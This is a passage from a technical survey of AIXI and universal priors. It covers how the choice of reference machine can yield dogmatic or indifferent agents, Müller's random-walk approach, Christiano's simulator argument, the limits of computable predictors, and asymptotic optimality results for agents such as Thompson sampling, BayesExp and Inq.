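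*From AGI to ASI* repeats the common view that the choice of universal Turing machine is irrelevant in the limit, but allows that it may matter in practice. For an agent, the choice can also matter in the limit, since AIXI with a dogmatic prior may keep to its policy forever. The report suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on them. Whoever decides which sources are interesting would then determine the prior's weights.

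## Can one universal machine be singled out?

Excluding unnatural universal machines can rescue AIXI's optimality only if "natural" has a definition, and so far every attempt at one has either let bad machines through or relied on a machine chosen beforehand. The most common reply to the bad priors is that nobody would use the machines behind them. On this view, a machine that gives high prior weight to environments that can send the agent to hell is plainly contrived, and an ordinary one, such as an interpreter for a common programming language, would avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their two priors should count as unnatural.

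### How far the bad machines are from an ordinary one

An obvious yardstick is compiler size, the number of extra bits one machine needs to run another's programs. Let $U$ be an ordinary machine and $U'$ a bad one. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds in both directions:

| Prior that U′ produces | Extra bits to run U on U′ | Extra bits to run U′ on U |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic prior | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) |
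| Indifference prior | m | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $U$ on $U$ itself, $\pi$ is the policy that the dogmatic prior enforces, and $m$ is the agent's lifetime.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $-\log_2\varepsilon$ is 6.64, so seven bits are enough. A machine of this kind is easy to describe. It reads seven bits, and if they are all zeros, it runs the rest of the program exactly as $U$ would. After any other seven bits it also runs the rest as $U$ would, but it watches the agent's actions and pays 0 forever from the first departure from $\pi$. Of the 128 possible openings, 127 carry the threat. The agent therefore starts out 99.2 per cent sure that leaving $\pi$ leads to hell, and leaving is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008. (The mixture that Leike and Hutter write down gives the ordinary prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, which would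 take eight bits, but only the ratio of the two weights matters.)

Seven bits matter very little for a predictor, because they raise Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error by only $\frac12\ln 2\times 7$, or about 2.4. Suppose the dogma is "always pull $\alpha$", but somebody else pulls the levers and the machine only forecasts. The first time this person pulls $\beta$, the forecast is badly wrong. That refutes the threat, which then no longer affects the forecasts.

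An agent with the same machine pulls the levers itself, so it never sees that refutation. It can stay with $\alpha$ forever and earn half the reward $\beta$ would give if $\nu_1$ is the true environment. Even a stronger dogma, with an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, takes only 30 bits and adds only about 10.4 to the bound.

The indifference prior's machine, $U'$, is much further from $U$. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so anything with a short program on $U$ needs nearly $m$ extra bits on $U'$. Requiring a machine to run $U$ with at most 100 extra bits would exclude $U'$ for any lifetime well above 100 steps, but it would still admit every dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon$ of at least $2^{-100}$.

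### Short compilers in both directions

In his 2005 book, Hutter considered the reverse requirement, that a reference machine can run the chosen machine with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter discuss imposing both requirements together, in the hope of excluding machines that give very short programs to complicated and unusual environments.

This does exclude many dogmatic priors. In the example with a lifetime of 10 steps, dogmatic priors can enforce any of $2^{1023}$ policies. But a program that makes $U$ simulate a dogmatic machine has to specify the policy. If the designer allows 100 bits for this, fewer than $2^{101}$ policies remain, because there are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of at most 100 bits.

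Unfortunately, the surviving policies include some of the worst. "Do nothing" and "always pull $\alpha$" each take only a few bits to state. Specifying $\varepsilon$ adds little, since 0.01 and one in a billion are both easy to write down. A dogmatic machine for "do nothing" therefore has a description on $U$ that is only slightly longer than $U$'s own.

The rule also needs a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of that machine. The problem is clearest when the rule requires short compilers in both directions, because closeness between machines is then symmetric. A designer who started from the dogmatic machine could follow the rule and keep that machine.

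The two compilers differ in length. The dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one with 7 extra bits, while the ordinary one may need hundreds to run the dogmatic one. Perhaps this asymmetry can be used to identify the natural machine without a reference.

### A random walk through all machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller builds on this asymmetry. He aims to give every universal machine a probability, so that one can average over all their priors instead of choosing one. Unnatural machines should get a low probability because they are hard to imitate.

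His opening example starts with a million coin tosses, recorded as a string $s$. An ordinary machine $U_{\text{nice}}$ almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so random program bits produce it with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, $U_{\text{bad}}$ skips that bit and runs the rest as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would. The one-bit program alone gives $s$ a probability of one half on $U_{\text{bad}}$, and longer programs that print $s$ add slightly to this. $U_{\text{bad}}$ can simulate $U_{\text{nice}}$ with one extra bit, while $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million extra bits to simulate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because the program has to contain $s$.

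Müller turns such comparisons into a random walk between universal machines. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it acts as a machine that takes the rest of the program as input, which may be a different machine from the original. For example, after reading a 1, $U_{\text{bad}}$ acts as $U_{\text{nice}}$. The walk continues bit by bit and avoids any step after which the machine would no longer be universal. It moves from $U_{\text{bad}}$ to $U_{\text{nice}}$ in one step, but returning requires about a million particular bits in a row.

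The walk should therefore visit $U_{\text{nice}}$ far more often than $U_{\text{bad}}$ in the long run. It is a Markov process, so the next step depends only on the current position. Such a process may have a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the positions that stays the same from one step to the next. If this walk had one, the distribution would be a natural measure over machines that nobody had to choose.

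Müller proves that it has none. He constructs a chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, in which $M_i$ reads the next $i$ bits. If all of them are zeros, it turns into an ordinary machine $U$, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the chain is universal, since enough zeros always lead back to $U$. But the chance of leaving the chain is one half at $M_1$, a quarter at $M_2$, an eighth at $M_3$, and so on. The probability of never leaving is

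$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\cdots\approx 0.289$$

The walk can reach $M_1$ from any universal machine, so it eventually leaves any given machine for good, and the share of time it spends there tends to zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. The seventh machine closely resembles the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because seven zeros lead to ordinary behaviour and all other openings lead somewhere else.

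Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to the same fixed machine whenever a particular string occurs in its program. If the string has two bits, the fixed machine gets a probability of at least one quarter, but someone has to choose both the machine and the string.

Even within such a set, a bad machine need not be improbable. Müller shows that if machine $D$ can imitate machine $C$ with $k$ extra bits, and $C$ can imitate $D$ with $l$ extra bits, then $D$ is between $2^{-l}$ and $2^k$ times as probable as $C$. His machines take no actions, but the proof does not depend on that. If the dogmatic machine needs 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one and the ordinary one needs, say, 300 for the reverse, the dogmatic machine could be anywhere from $2^{-300}$ to 128 times as probable as the ordinary one. The method would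 be most likely to succeed if the average contained many dogmas that contradict each other, each with little weight.

### Why full neutrality is impossible, or useless

Müller also gives an argument against every other attempt of this kind. To measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas, we first have to write the state as a string, perhaps by listing all the positions and then all the velocities, or the reverse. A computable rule turns one string into the other, but the two may differ in complexity. Müller sees nothing that could make one encoding the right one, and concludes that some dependence on the machine will always remain.

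No probability distribution over strings is unaffected by every computable renaming of the strings. Under such a distribution, each string would be as probable as every string it could be renamed to. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal probabilities have a finite sum only if they are all zero.

Even a requirement of neutrality only between simple renamings would depend on the choice of machine. The simplicity of a renaming is the length of a program that performs it, and this length varies between machines. This is true even when the difference seems obvious, as between exchanging all zeros and ones, which surely seems simple, and exchanging the string "0" with one particular string of a million random bits, which does not.

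For an agent, neutrality can be harmful even where it is possible. The names of actions are also conventions, and one could exchange the names of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at any step. Suppose a prior for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps is neutral in the sense that it stays the same under all these exchanges. Since the exchanges can turn any sequence of actions into any other, the probabilities of the percepts cannot depend on the actions. This is the indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. To make an agent prefer one action to another, one has to give up some neutrality, but we cannot tell from this argument how much.

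### What an ordinary programming language would do

There is good reason to think that ordinary machines aren't dogmatic. On an ordinary machine, adding a threat to an environment makes its program longer, because the extra code has to specify the policy, compare each action with it, and switch to reward 0 after a departure. If this takes 20 bits, the version with the threat starts with about a millionth of the weight of the version without it. A promise of heaven for the same departure takes about as many bits, so it roughly offsets the threat. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that a dogma held with 99 per cent certainty requires a machine built for the purpose.

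Milder biases can arise even in respectable programming languages. In the lever example, the agent's first choice depended on which of two programs was two bits shorter, and that could easily differ between two such languages. Restricting the choice to respectable languages would therefore rule out the most extreme failures but still leave AIXI with many possible behaviours, some much worse than others in the true environment.

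There is no agreed measure of a universal machine's simplicity. One could count the states and symbols of a Turing machine, but a machine with fewer states may need more symbols, and other kinds of computer would need a different count. Counting the gears or transistors needed to build the machine would tie the prior to the physics of our universe, which the agent is supposed to discover.

Paul Christiano pointed out a less obvious danger in 2016. The universal prior penalises long programs but not long running times, so a short program can contain the laws and starting conditions of an entire universe. Intelligent beings might evolve there, realise that agents elsewhere rely on a universal prior, and run simulations that match everything such an agent has seen. They could later make the simulation deviate from the agent's real surroundings in whatever way suits them. A program for this need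 not be much longer than one for the real surroundings, which also has to specify laws, a starting state and a location. If so, the prior would contain threats and bribes even if nobody had designed the universal machine to produce them.

The argument is informal and might fail in several ways. The simulators' aims might conflict and cancel out. An agent that can only approximate the prior may be unable to guess what they want. Each day without interference is evidence against simulators who would have acted by then, though not against those who are still waiting. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that a harmless-looking machine gives a harmless prior.

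### When the predictor has to be computable

Solomonoff's predictor is safe on any universal machine, but it is incomputable, and the computable predictors that might replace it don't share this safety.

Hilary Putnam published a recipe in 1963 for defeating any computable predictor. The sequence starts with 0. Each later symbol is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Yet after the first symbol, the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

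Laplace's rule (successes plus one, divided by trials plus two) fails on a simple sequence in which each symbol is the one the rule considers less likely, with ties going to 0. If a 1 counts as a success, the estimate after 0 is 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. After 01 it is 2/4, so the next is 0. After 010 it is 2/5, so the next is 1. On the resulting sequence, 010101…, Laplace's rule never does better than a coin toss. Its squared error is at least a quarter at every step, so the total grows without limit. For Solomonoff's predictor, the total has a finite expectation whichever machine it uses.

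A different computable predictor could easily learn the alternating sequence but fail on another sequence. The predictions of two such predictors may never converge, even if both receive the same data forever. The theorem that Solomonoff predictors on different machines converge requires each predictor to assign positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the other, and computable approximations need not meet this condition.

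This creates a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff prediction. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders usually answer that all machines lead to the same predictions in the long run. When critics object that nobody can run the predictor, they usually answer that it has computable approximations. But these approximations needn't agree in the long run, so the first answer doesn't apply to them. Agreement could be restored by allowing only approximations under which the same sequences are possible. By Putnam's argument, however, these would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which a universal predictor is not supposed to do. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher who has written extensively on Solomonoff's theory, also concludes that Putnam's argument stands.

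A defender might reply that the approximations are only a means of calculation, and that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one. Leike gives this some mathematical support by proving that AIXI, if allowed a small error $\varepsilon$, is limit computable, which means a program can keep revising its choice of action and will eventually settle on a good one. But the program's output doesn't show when it has settled. An agent with a deadline has to act on the program's current choice, which may still depend heavily on the machine and the method of approximation.

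### The prior as a personal choice

A subjective Bayesian would find most of this unsurprising, because they take a prior to express somebody's beliefs and don't need a formula to single it out. Leonard Savage, a founder of this view, accepted that honest people might keep disagreeing even if they communicated freely. On this view, the bad priors show only that an agent with absurd beliefs acts absurdly. Leike and Hutter come close to this position when they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

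One proposal, credited to a 2014 paper by Sunehag and Hutter, is to make the choice of machine part of the agent's task. It treats Occam's razor as an instruction instead of a fact about the world. Simple explanations can't be the right ones on every machine, so the agent should look for a machine on which its world has a short program.

That advice is sensible for the parts of the world the agent has seen, but it does not protect against a dogma. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the dogmatic machine gives its whole history exactly the same probability as the ordinary machine, so looking for the machine that best fits the history cannot distinguish the two, however long the history is.

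Designers could instead build their own beliefs into the agent. Hardly anybody is 99.2 per cent sure that pulling a harmless-looking lever leads to eternal hell, so a prior that accurately reflected their beliefs would not contain this dogma. In principle, this is probably the best answer to bad priors, because it replaces the search for a correct prior with a search for one that is right for a particular person or group.

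The right prior would be hard to find, because people have no opinion about most computable environments, and the opinions they do have may be inconsistent. Even a formula for it would not be enough, because an agent with limited computing power cannot work out all the formula's consequences at once. At first the agent would act on an approximation of the formula, with errors that its designers didn't choose.

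### Training the agent first

Such errors are a reason to train even an agent with a carefully chosen prior. Operators could override its choices for a while and also give it records of what happened when others acted, which would supply evidence the agent won't collect on its own. AIXI can learn from such records as well as from a history it produced itself.

A theorem supports this. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2013 that if an agent starts with an information-seeking policy, which picks the actions expected to reveal most about the environment, a Bayesian mixture learns to predict the value of every policy, including those the agent isn't following. Leike uses this to argue that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if another policy does enough exploring for it. As the exploration gets longer, the policy that looks best to the agent afterwards approaches the best one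 available from that point on. The argument holds for any universal prior, so in the limit training removes the effect of the choice of machine.

But the limit may be a long way off, because the data may not bear on the agent's mistake, as with a threat that takes effect only after training ends. The quantity of data is rarely the problem, since a camera records far more than seven bits, or even seven thousand, in a second. The operators also can't rely on simplicity to keep the delay short, because a program can write $10^{100}$ almost as briefly as 1,000. A delay far longer than any possible training therefore adds only a few bits to the program's length.

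A training period can't fully replace a good prior, because the prior determines what the agent infers about new situations from its training observations. On an ordinary machine, a million harmless departures are good evidence that the next one will be harmless too, because the program without a delayed threat is shorter. They are no evidence of this if the machine favours the delayed threat.

This matters most where a test would be too dangerous, as with the agent that expects great benefits from blowing up the sun. People handle such cases by reasoning from safer experiments. They know roughly what would happen to the Earth without the sun because the physical laws they test in laboratories also apply outside them. The agent can do the same only if its prior gives enough weight to laws that cover both cases, compared with rules that make an exception for the sun.

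Imposing a minimum rate of exploration on every agent, whatever its prior, would not help. An agent that has to try everything will eventually try something fatal, and the right amount of exploration depends on how plausible the dangers are, which again depends on the prior.

An agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, and one with a bad enough prior could complete any feasible training and still hold its worst belief. Training helps most with priors between these extremes, which are wrong about things the agent can safely try. A precise description of these priors would be more useful to a designer than a proof that one universal machine is natural.

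## Optimality in the long run

Training removes the effect of a bad prior by making the agent explore, but an agent could also explore enough on its own. Asymptotic optimality requires this. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, its value converges to the best value it could still achieve. The definition doesn't depend on a prior, and unlike Pareto optimality, it excludes many policies, including AIXI.

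### Four kinds of convergence

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $h$ the history before step $t$. The gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h)$$

Both values start from the history that the agent itself has produced. If an agent has ended up in hell by mistake, its gap is 0 because the optimal policy would do just as poorly from there, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out.

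A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if its gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. Since the history is usually random, "goes to zero" can mean several things:

| Form | Condition in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, Δₜ → 0 |
| In mean | The expected value of Δₜ → 0 |
| In probability | For every ε > 0, the probability that Δₜ > ε goes to 0 |
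| Weak | With probability 1, the average of Δ₁, …, Δₜ → 0 |

The strong form implies the other three. Convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent here because the gap is always between 0 and 1. Neither implies the weak form or follows from it.

An agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal without being asymptotically optimal in mean. Suppose one lever always gives reward 1, the other always gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one otherwise. Over the first million steps, the gaps between the optimal value and the agent's value add up to less than 20. Their average converges to zero because the bad pulls become ever rarer, so the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. But just before each bad pull the gap is always at least 0.1, so the expected gap doesn't converge to zero.

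The second agent divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last. At the start of the $n$th block, it chooses one lever for the whole block, picking the bad one with probability $1/n$. This probability goes to zero, so the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. But the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent picks the bad lever in infinitely many blocks. When each of these blocks ends, it makes up about half of all steps so far, which brings the average gap back to about one half.

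### Where the prior went

The definition treats all environments in the class alike, so it does not require a choice of weights. Most agents that satisfy it use a prior, but any prior that gives every environment a positive weight works.

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) proves that a version of this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment.

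Under the dogmatic prior for "always pull $\alpha$", with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\nu_1$ as the true environment, AIXI would pull $\alpha$ forever, but a Thompson sampler eventually pulls $\beta$. Once the evidence has ruled out $\nu_2$, the sampler draws the version of $\nu_1$ without the threat about once in 101 draws. It then pulls $\beta$, doesn't go to hell, and rules out the threat permanently. If it follows each draw for 44 steps, this takes about 4,400 steps on average. With an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, it takes about 44 billion.

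The prior therefore still greatly affects how fast the agent learns. It also affects how fast Solomonoff's predictor learns, but that predictor's total error is bounded. The choice of environment class still matters too, because none of these guarantees covers an environment to which the agent gives no weight.

### Why AIXI fails

In his 2005 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) showed that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended this result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. As Leike states the theorem, no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in a class that contains all computable environments.

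The proof uses two environments. In the first, $\mu$, lever $\beta$ gives a reward of 0.5. Lever $\alpha$ gives no reward and blocks all reward for a while, whatever the agent does next. A pull at step $t$ blocks reward until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight is left. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this takes 459 steps for a pull at step 100 and 917 steps for a pull at step 10,000. After that, the levers work as before. The best policy in $\mu$ is to pull $\beta$ forever, which has a value of 0.5.

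Suppose AIXI pulled $\alpha$ infinitely often in $\mu$. Just before a pull at step $t$, its actual value is at most $1/t$. The value AIXI expects approaches its actual value by on-policy convergence, so before late pulls AIXI must expect a value close to zero.

But AIXI always has an alternative that it rates more highly. Since $\mu$ predicts every percept with certainty and is always right, Bayes' rule never pushes its weight below the prior weight $w_\mu$. Pulling $\beta$ forever is worth 0.5 in $\mu$, and therefore

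$$V^*_\xi(h)\;\ge\;w_\mu(h)\times\tfrac12\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,w_\mu$$

The right-hand side is a positive constant, so AIXI's expected value can't stay above it while falling towards zero. AIXI therefore pulls $\alpha$ only finitely often. Let $t_0$ be a step after its last pull.

The second environment, $\nu$, is identical to $\mu$ before step $t_0$, but from then on, pulling $\alpha$ leads to heaven. $\nu$ is computable because a program can contain the number $t_0$. AIXI receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it acts the same way and pulls $\beta$ forever. Its value is 0.5, while a single pull of $\alpha$ would raise its reward to 1 forever. The gap between AIXI's value and the optimal value is exactly 0.5 at every step from $t_0$ on, which rules out even weak asymptotic optimality.

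Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI decides that its present course is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile. The dogmatic prior has similar results, but a designer has to choose it with a particular policy in mind. Orseau's argument works for every prior, and only the step $t_0$ depends on the prior. It also works without the threat of a permanent penalty, since the penalty for pulling $\alpha$ in $\mu$ always ends.

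One can defend AIXI here. Nothing in its experience contradicts $\nu$, so it never rules $\nu$ out, but it judges $\nu$ too improbable to justify another long spell without reward. Most people give up on a restaurant after enough terrible meals, although it may have hired a better cook since. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep going back, at ever longer intervals, even if the food never improved.

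### The self-optimizing theorem and its histories

Orseau's result that AIXI does not converge to the optimum seems to contradict Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, under which a Bayes-optimal policy converges to the optimum if any policy does. Thompson sampling converges in AIXI's class, so the theorem appears to imply that AIXI should too.

The answer lies in which histories the theorem covers. Let some policy $\pi$ interact with the true environment $\mu$ and produce a history. Suppose there is a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that, on this history and with probability 1,

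$$V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\pi_t}_\nu(h)\to 0\quad\text{for every }\nu\text{ in the class}$$

Then the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ also goes to zero on this history. Hutter noted in 2002 that this holds only for action histories that satisfy the condition. A claim about AIXI's own future requires a history that AIXI itself produces. Because AIXI's actions are hard to characterise, one usually has to prove the condition for all action histories. Leike writes that the theorem has caused great confusion because the version in Hutter's 2005 book is not very explicit on this point.

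The proof compares $\pi_\xi$ with $\pi_t$ under the agent's current weights:

$$w_\mu(h)\big(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big)\;\to\;0$$

All values are those after $h$. The first inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, and the second because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi_\xi$. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment doesn't shrink to zero, so the gap must shrink to zero.

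Thompson sampling satisfies the condition, at best, only on histories it produces. AIXI's history in Orseau's example contains no pull of $\alpha$ after $t_0$, so it can't be used to distinguish $\mu$ from $\nu$. To satisfy the condition, a policy $\pi_t$ taking over at this point would have to be nearly optimal in both. If it pulls $\beta$ forever, it loses 0.5 in $\nu$, and if it pulls $\alpha$, it loses almost 0.5 in $\mu$. No sequence of policies satisfies the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

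Hutter also proved a version for average reward over a fixed lifetime, which uses only values at the start and so involves no history. This version doesn't help AIXI either, because in a class where the first action alone can lead to heaven or hell, no policy satisfies the condition in every environment.

The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes if the effective horizon grows without bound. Let $\pi_t$ ignore the history, act at random for a while to estimate how the process works, and then follow the best policy for that estimate. This works equally well whatever happened before step $t$, so the condition holds on every history, including AIXI's.

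Because the horizon grows, the random phase uses only a small share of the remaining discount weight. With the discount $1/t^2$, a random phase of 1,000 steps that starts at step one million uses about 0.1 per cent of it. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, a phase of the same length uses more than 99.99 per cent, whenever it starts. An agent with such a fixed horizon can remain stuck in a dogma even in an ergodic process.

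For average reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter's proof also gives a rate of convergence if the class is finite. The comparison policy explores for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, which loses at most a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the reward and leaves estimation errors of about the same size. For a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000 steps and loses about 1 per cent of the reward to exploration and another 1 per cent to estimation errors, up to constants that depend on the environment.

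### What deterministic agents cannot do

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that, for every reasonable discount function, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. Weakly asymptotically optimal agents exist for some discount functions, including geometric ones, but not for others.

Orseau's two environments show why the strong form fails. In $\mu$, a deterministic policy pulls $\alpha$ either infinitely often or only finitely often. If it pulls $\alpha$ infinitely often, its value just before each late pull is close to 0, although 0.5 is attainable. If it pulls $\alpha$ only finitely often, there is a matching environment $\nu$ in which pulling $\alpha$ after the policy's last pull leads to heaven, so the policy stays 0.5 below the optimum forever. To be optimal at every late step, an agent must eventually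 stop exploring, but it can then miss a change in the environment.

The weak form allows an agent to keep exploring forever, as long as the share of time it spends exploring tends to zero. A deterministic policy cannot do this if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because the agent may have to follow a long path for an entire effective horizon to check whether it leads to a reward. With the discount $1/t^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a check that begins at step $t$ takes about $99t$ steps, so when it ends the agent has spent 99 per cent of its time on it.

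In 2015, Leike and Hutter reviewed the notions of optimality and listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing this theorem. Leike stressed in his 2016 thesis that the theorem covers only deterministic policies.

The restriction matters because a policy's value is an average over its future coin tosses. Suppose an agent in $\mu$ pulls $\alpha$ at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ whenever the levers work. It will probably not pull $\alpha$ soon after step 1,000, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its gap at that step is at most 0.005, and the gap keeps shrinking. Once it has pulled $\alpha$ and reward is blocked, the optimal policy has to wait too, so the gap is still small. Because the probabilities $1/t$ sum to infinity, the agent pulls $\alpha$ infinitely often with probability 1, and will discover heaven if there is one. A randomising agent can therefore be strongly asymptotically optimal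 in these environments.

No computable agent, whether or not it randomises, is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any computable policy, a computable environment can calculate the policy's action probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for the lever that the policy is less likely to pull. The policy then receives at most 0.5 per step on average, while another policy could receive 1. Putnam used the same method against predictors.

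### Agents that explore enough

Several agents do better than AIXI by this standard. They differ in how they decide when to explore, and in what they assume:

| Agent | Form of asymptotic optimality | Class of environments | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Any countable class | The horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | None about the discount |
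| Optimistic agents | Convergence to the optimal value | Finite and compact classes | The class is small in this sense |
| Inq | Strong | All computable environments | The horizon is bounded |
| AIQI | Strong, up to a chosen error ε | Any class that meets the assumption | The agent can predict its own returns |

**BayesExp**, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 doctoral thesis, adds exploration phases to AIXI. At each decision point, the agent calculates how much it could expect to learn about the environment over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows, for the whole horizon, the policy that maximises expected information. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold slowly falls to zero.

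Learning is measured as the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty about the environment, given by the entropy of its weights in bits. In the original lever example, with weights of 0.8 for $\nu_1$ and 0.2 for $\nu_2$, the entropy is 0.72 bits. One pull of $\alpha$ is expected to remove 0.12 bits, and a pull of $\beta$ removes none. An AIXI with $\gamma = 0.85$ never pulls $\alpha$, but BayesExp pulls it as long as the threshold is below the expected gain.

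Exploration becomes rare because the agent has a limited amount to learn. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 20 bits and the threshold is fixed at 0.01 bits. Under its prior, the agent should expect at most 2,000 exploration phases. With a horizon of 459 steps, these take up at most 918,000 steps, or about 9 per cent of the first ten million. Lattimore's theorem requires the horizon divided by the threshold to grow more slowly than time, so that the share of steps spent exploring goes to zero even as the threshold falls.

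A Thompson sampling agent has no separate exploration phases, but explores whenever it draws an environment whose best policy leads somewhere new. Leike explains the idea behind the result by sorting the environments into three groups. Some have a best policy that also works well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Some predict too much reward, and the lower rewards the agent receives count as evidence against them. Others predict too little. Following their best policies may never expose the error, but drawing an environment from the first group does, because its policy earns more than they predicted.

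The general proof takes another route, because in a random environment a low reward may be mere bad luck. As the agent learns, all the environments that keep appreciable weight come to agree about the consequences of the agent's own policy. For AIXI, that is a single plan. For a Thompson sampler, it includes the best policy of each of these environments, since the agent has an appreciable chance of drawing any of them. The environments must therefore agree about one another's best policies too. Write $\pi_\rho$ for the best policy in $\rho$. If the agent draws $\rho$, then

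$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi_\mu}_\rho \le V^{\pi_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi_\rho}_\mu$$

so the policy it follows is nearly as good in $\mu$ as the best one.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose the only way to check for a hidden reward is to pull $\alpha$ twice in a row, and there is no hidden reward. A Thompson sampler that has drawn an environment with the reward pulls $\alpha$ once and is then committed to a second pull, which the best policy for the true environment would not make. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap in value between the two policies after the first pull is at least 0.045, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, while *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* says that it is.

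The exploration can be very wasteful by a Bayesian's standards. In another of Leike's examples, the agent has 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.999, exactly one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always pulls the first lever gets only 0.1 less reward in total than one that always pulls the best lever. Even if a Thompson sampler makes a new draw after every pull, it tries about 50 of the zero-reward levers before it finds the best one, which gives only 0.001 more per step than the first.

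BayesExp can be even more wasteful, because it explores to learn everything about its environment, whereas a Thompson sampler explores only what would be worth trying in some plausible environment. Over an infinite timescale, this waste doesn't matter for either agent.

An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment that is still plausible were the true one. It then either gets the reward it hoped for or learns that it was wrong. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proved asymptotic optimality for such agents in finite and compact classes of arbitrary environments. For deterministic environments, they also bounded the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than a given amount below the optimum.

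Suppose there are ten deterministic candidates, one of which is true, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent's favourite candidate predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent's value is within 0.01 of the value it expected, which is at least the true optimum. The gap can be larger only in the 44 steps up to a refutation. At most nine candidates can be refuted, so the gap exceeds 0.01 in at most 396 steps, whichever candidate is true.

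This optimistic agent needs no prior. But for every possible next action, AIXI's class contains an environment that is consistent with the agent's history and gives maximal reward forever after that action. The agent would therefore pursue such rewards forever, even if it never found them. To avoid this, it would have to consider the environments gradually, and the order in which it did so would act much like a prior.

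The 2011 theorem left open whether a randomising agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq explores at random, with a probability that increases with how much it expects to learn, and otherwise acts as AIXI would. Because it has steadily less to learn, the probability of exploring goes to zero, and so does the reward it expects to lose by exploring.

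The guarantee requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. If the horizon grows, Inq may fail, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter "tenuously suspect" that every other agent would fail too. Inq is incomputable for the full class, but it would be computable for many smaller ones, such as any finite class of computable environments.

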